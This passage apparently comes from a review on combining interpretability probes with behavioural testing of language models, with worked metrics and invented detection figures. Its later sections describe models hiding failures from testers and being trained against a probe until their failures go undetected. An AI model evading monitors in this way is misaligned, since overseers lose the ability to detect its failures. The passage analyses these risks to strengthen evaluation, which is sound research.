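so the mixed features reconstruct the activations exactly as well. One solution might have separate features for speech and music, while another blends them. Requiring the features to be sparse narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Joshi and colleagues look for conditions that would. To separate a text's sentiment from its topic, for example, researchers need examples in which one changes without the other. How much precision they need depends on the purpose. A yes-or-no classifier can work with mixed features as long as the two classes remain separable, but editing one fact requires isolating it from the others.

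Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. This doesn't mean that half the findings are wrong, since the count depends partly on how they assigned everyday verbs to the ladder. For example, they counted "encodes" as a word that can imply a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe succeeded. Joshi and colleagues call the gaps "potential" and attribute them to the field's immature terminology.

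The line between interventions and counterfactuals is also less sharp for networks than for people. A doctor can't see what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt through the same weights with one activation changed and observe the alternative directly. Counterfactuals about concepts remain difficult. To find out whether a model would have misbehaved if it hadn't recognised a test, the researcher first has to decide which activations make up the recognition. Joshi and colleagues leave open when replacing activations gives a true counterfactual answer.

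Barez and colleagues propose a broader standard with five parts. *Attribution faithfulness* means that the importance a method assigns to a component matches the measured effect of changing it. *Completeness* is how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. *Stability* means that the finding holds under new random seeds, settings and wordings. *Causal validity* means that the component is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it. *Human interpretability* means that people can use the explanation, for instance to predict the model's answers better than they could without it.

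We can apply two of the formulas for causal validity to the "belief head" in Pythia that Wang and colleagues disabled. Accuracy on questions about another person's belief fell from 0.86 to 0.34, so

necessity = 1 − (performance with the component disabled / normal performance) = 1 − 0.34/0.86 ≈ 0.60

Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested. Accuracy on the real location stayed the same, which gives 0.52 / (0.52 + 0) = 1, a perfect score. But suppose the head only copies place names from the prompt, and accuracy also fell by 0.52 on a copying test that involves no beliefs. Specificity would then be 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.52) = 0.5, so the score depends on whether researchers thought of the right alternative explanation.

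One of the stability measures deals with rewording:

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect across wordings / average squared effect)

Consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of a component's effects to their mean square. If disabling the component lowers performance by 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 under four wordings, consistency is 1 − 0.01/0.10 = 0.9. If disabling it lowers performance by 0.4 under two wordings and raises it by 0.2 under the other two, consistency is 1 − 0.09/0.10 = 0.1. In the second case the component affects performance under every wording, but nobody could use it to predict behaviour because the direction of the effect changes.

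Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics aren't the only reasonable ones, that their thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that a full evaluation would take a lot of resources. Most of the framework's formulas for causal effects depend on a number *M* that scores the model's behaviour, and the recommended procedure begins with a set of behavioural tests, but none of its five parts checks whether those tests measure the intended construct. A circuit could score perfectly on all five and explain only how a model passes a bad honesty test. Behavioural researchers would have to supply a standard for judging the tests, which is a good practical reason for the two fields to work together.

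### Known answers, shared inputs and new models

Researchers know a model's behaviour when they plant a trait in it, and its internal state when they insert a concept, as Lindsey did. They could try to combine the two by training a model to recommend the worst flight whenever its activation along a chosen direction exceeds a set value. They could then check whether behavioural testers find the behaviour and interpretability researchers find the internal trigger, since both would be known in advance. Such a model would be artificial, so success would show only that the methods can work.

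Studies such as McGovern and colleagues' comparison of probes and prompts have failed to take both measurements on the same models and inputs, though this sounds easy. The safest procedure is to record the activations during the run that produces the answer, and to repeat this in the varied contexts that Friedman and Duede recommend. With a closed model, only the developer and people given access to its activations can do this.

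Findings that hold across different models are the hardest to obtain. A direction found in one network can't be copied directly into another, because the same position in the activations can mean different things in different networks. The method for finding the direction might carry over, and so might a general regularity such as "information becomes readable before it affects the output". Researchers can test a method by fixing it and its threshold before a new model appears, then using it to predict the new model's behaviour from its activations.

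The results so far are modest. Xun's pattern reappeared only weakly in OLMo-2, and the replication of emotion directions in Gemma left out the causal tests. Joshi and colleagues cite failures even within one model, such as edits to a stored fact that revert when someone rephrases the question. A company that refits its probes for every release will need new behavioural evidence each time to show that the probes still work.

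### Whether integration destroys independence

One objection to joining the two fields is that two measurements are worth more than one only if they make different mistakes. In this invented example, an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts, and in 100 of them the model has failed in some way. A behavioural test catches 60 of the failures and raises 90 false alarms. A probe catches 55 and raises 80. If their errors are independent, flagging a transcript when either one fires gives

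failures caught = 100 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.45) = 82

false alarms = 900 × (1 − 810/900 × 820/900) = 162

If the probe catches only failures that the behavioural test already caught, it detects no new failures. The evaluator still has to deal with the probe's false alarms, unless the test raised the same ones.

| Rule for flagging a transcript | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
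|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Either fires, all errors independent | 82 | 162 | 34% |
| Either fires, probe catches nothing new | 60 | 162 | 27% |
| Both fire, all errors independent | 33 | 8 | 80% |
| Both fire, probe catches nothing new | 55 | 8 | 87% |

The last two rows complicate the objection. An evaluator who wants to miss as few failures as possible needs a probe that catches failures the behavioural test misses. But if the goal is to confirm a suspicion before acting on it, it is better for the probe and the test to catch the same failures, as long as their false alarms remain independent.

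Researchers can't tell from each detector's accuracy how much the two overlap, so they have to run both on the same known failures and count the ones both catch. If the detectors are independent, about 33 of the 100 failures should be caught by both, and the number will usually fall between 28 and 38. If they share 50, the probe adds less than it seems to. A probe that specialised in the failures the test misses would add more than an independent one, and the two together could catch all 100.

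Closer integration can increase the overlap when researchers train a probe on labels from the behavioural test. How much damage this does depends on the test's errors. Let *p* be the chance that a transcript with given activations contains a failure. If the test misses 40% of failures and flags 10% of harmless transcripts purely at random, then

chance of a flag = 0.6*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.5*p*

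This rises steadily with *p*. A probe that learned to predict the flags perfectly would therefore rank the transcripts by their true risk, even though 90 of its 150 positive labels were wrong, and with a suitable threshold it could catch failures that the test missed. But if the test mostly missed fluent, confident lies, those lies would be labelled "harmless" and the probe would learn to pass them too. Probes can overcome random errors in behavioural labels but tend to reproduce systematic errors, such as those that arise when a model hides its failures from testers.

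Training a model against a probe is riskier. The developer rewards the model for lowering the probe's reading, which the model may do by failing less often or by failing in ways the probe can't detect. If it still fails 100 times but the probe now catches only 5, the combined detector catches 100 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.95) = 62 failures instead of 82. The probe's alarms, true and false, also drop from 135 to 85, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

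The objection is strong against sharing labels and training signals, but much weaker against sharing constructs and theories. In colour vision, one theory explained both people's colour matches and the responses of single cones, and the agreement was convincing because researchers had measured the cones without using the matching data. AI developers could follow that example by keeping at least one probe out of training and fitting it to labels from another source, such as planted traits. They would also have to avoid using the probe to choose between versions of a model, since repeated selection is a slow form of training. Even then, the probe may stop working if it reads the same direction as one used in training. A developer who reserves a good probe also gives up the chance to use it to improve the model.
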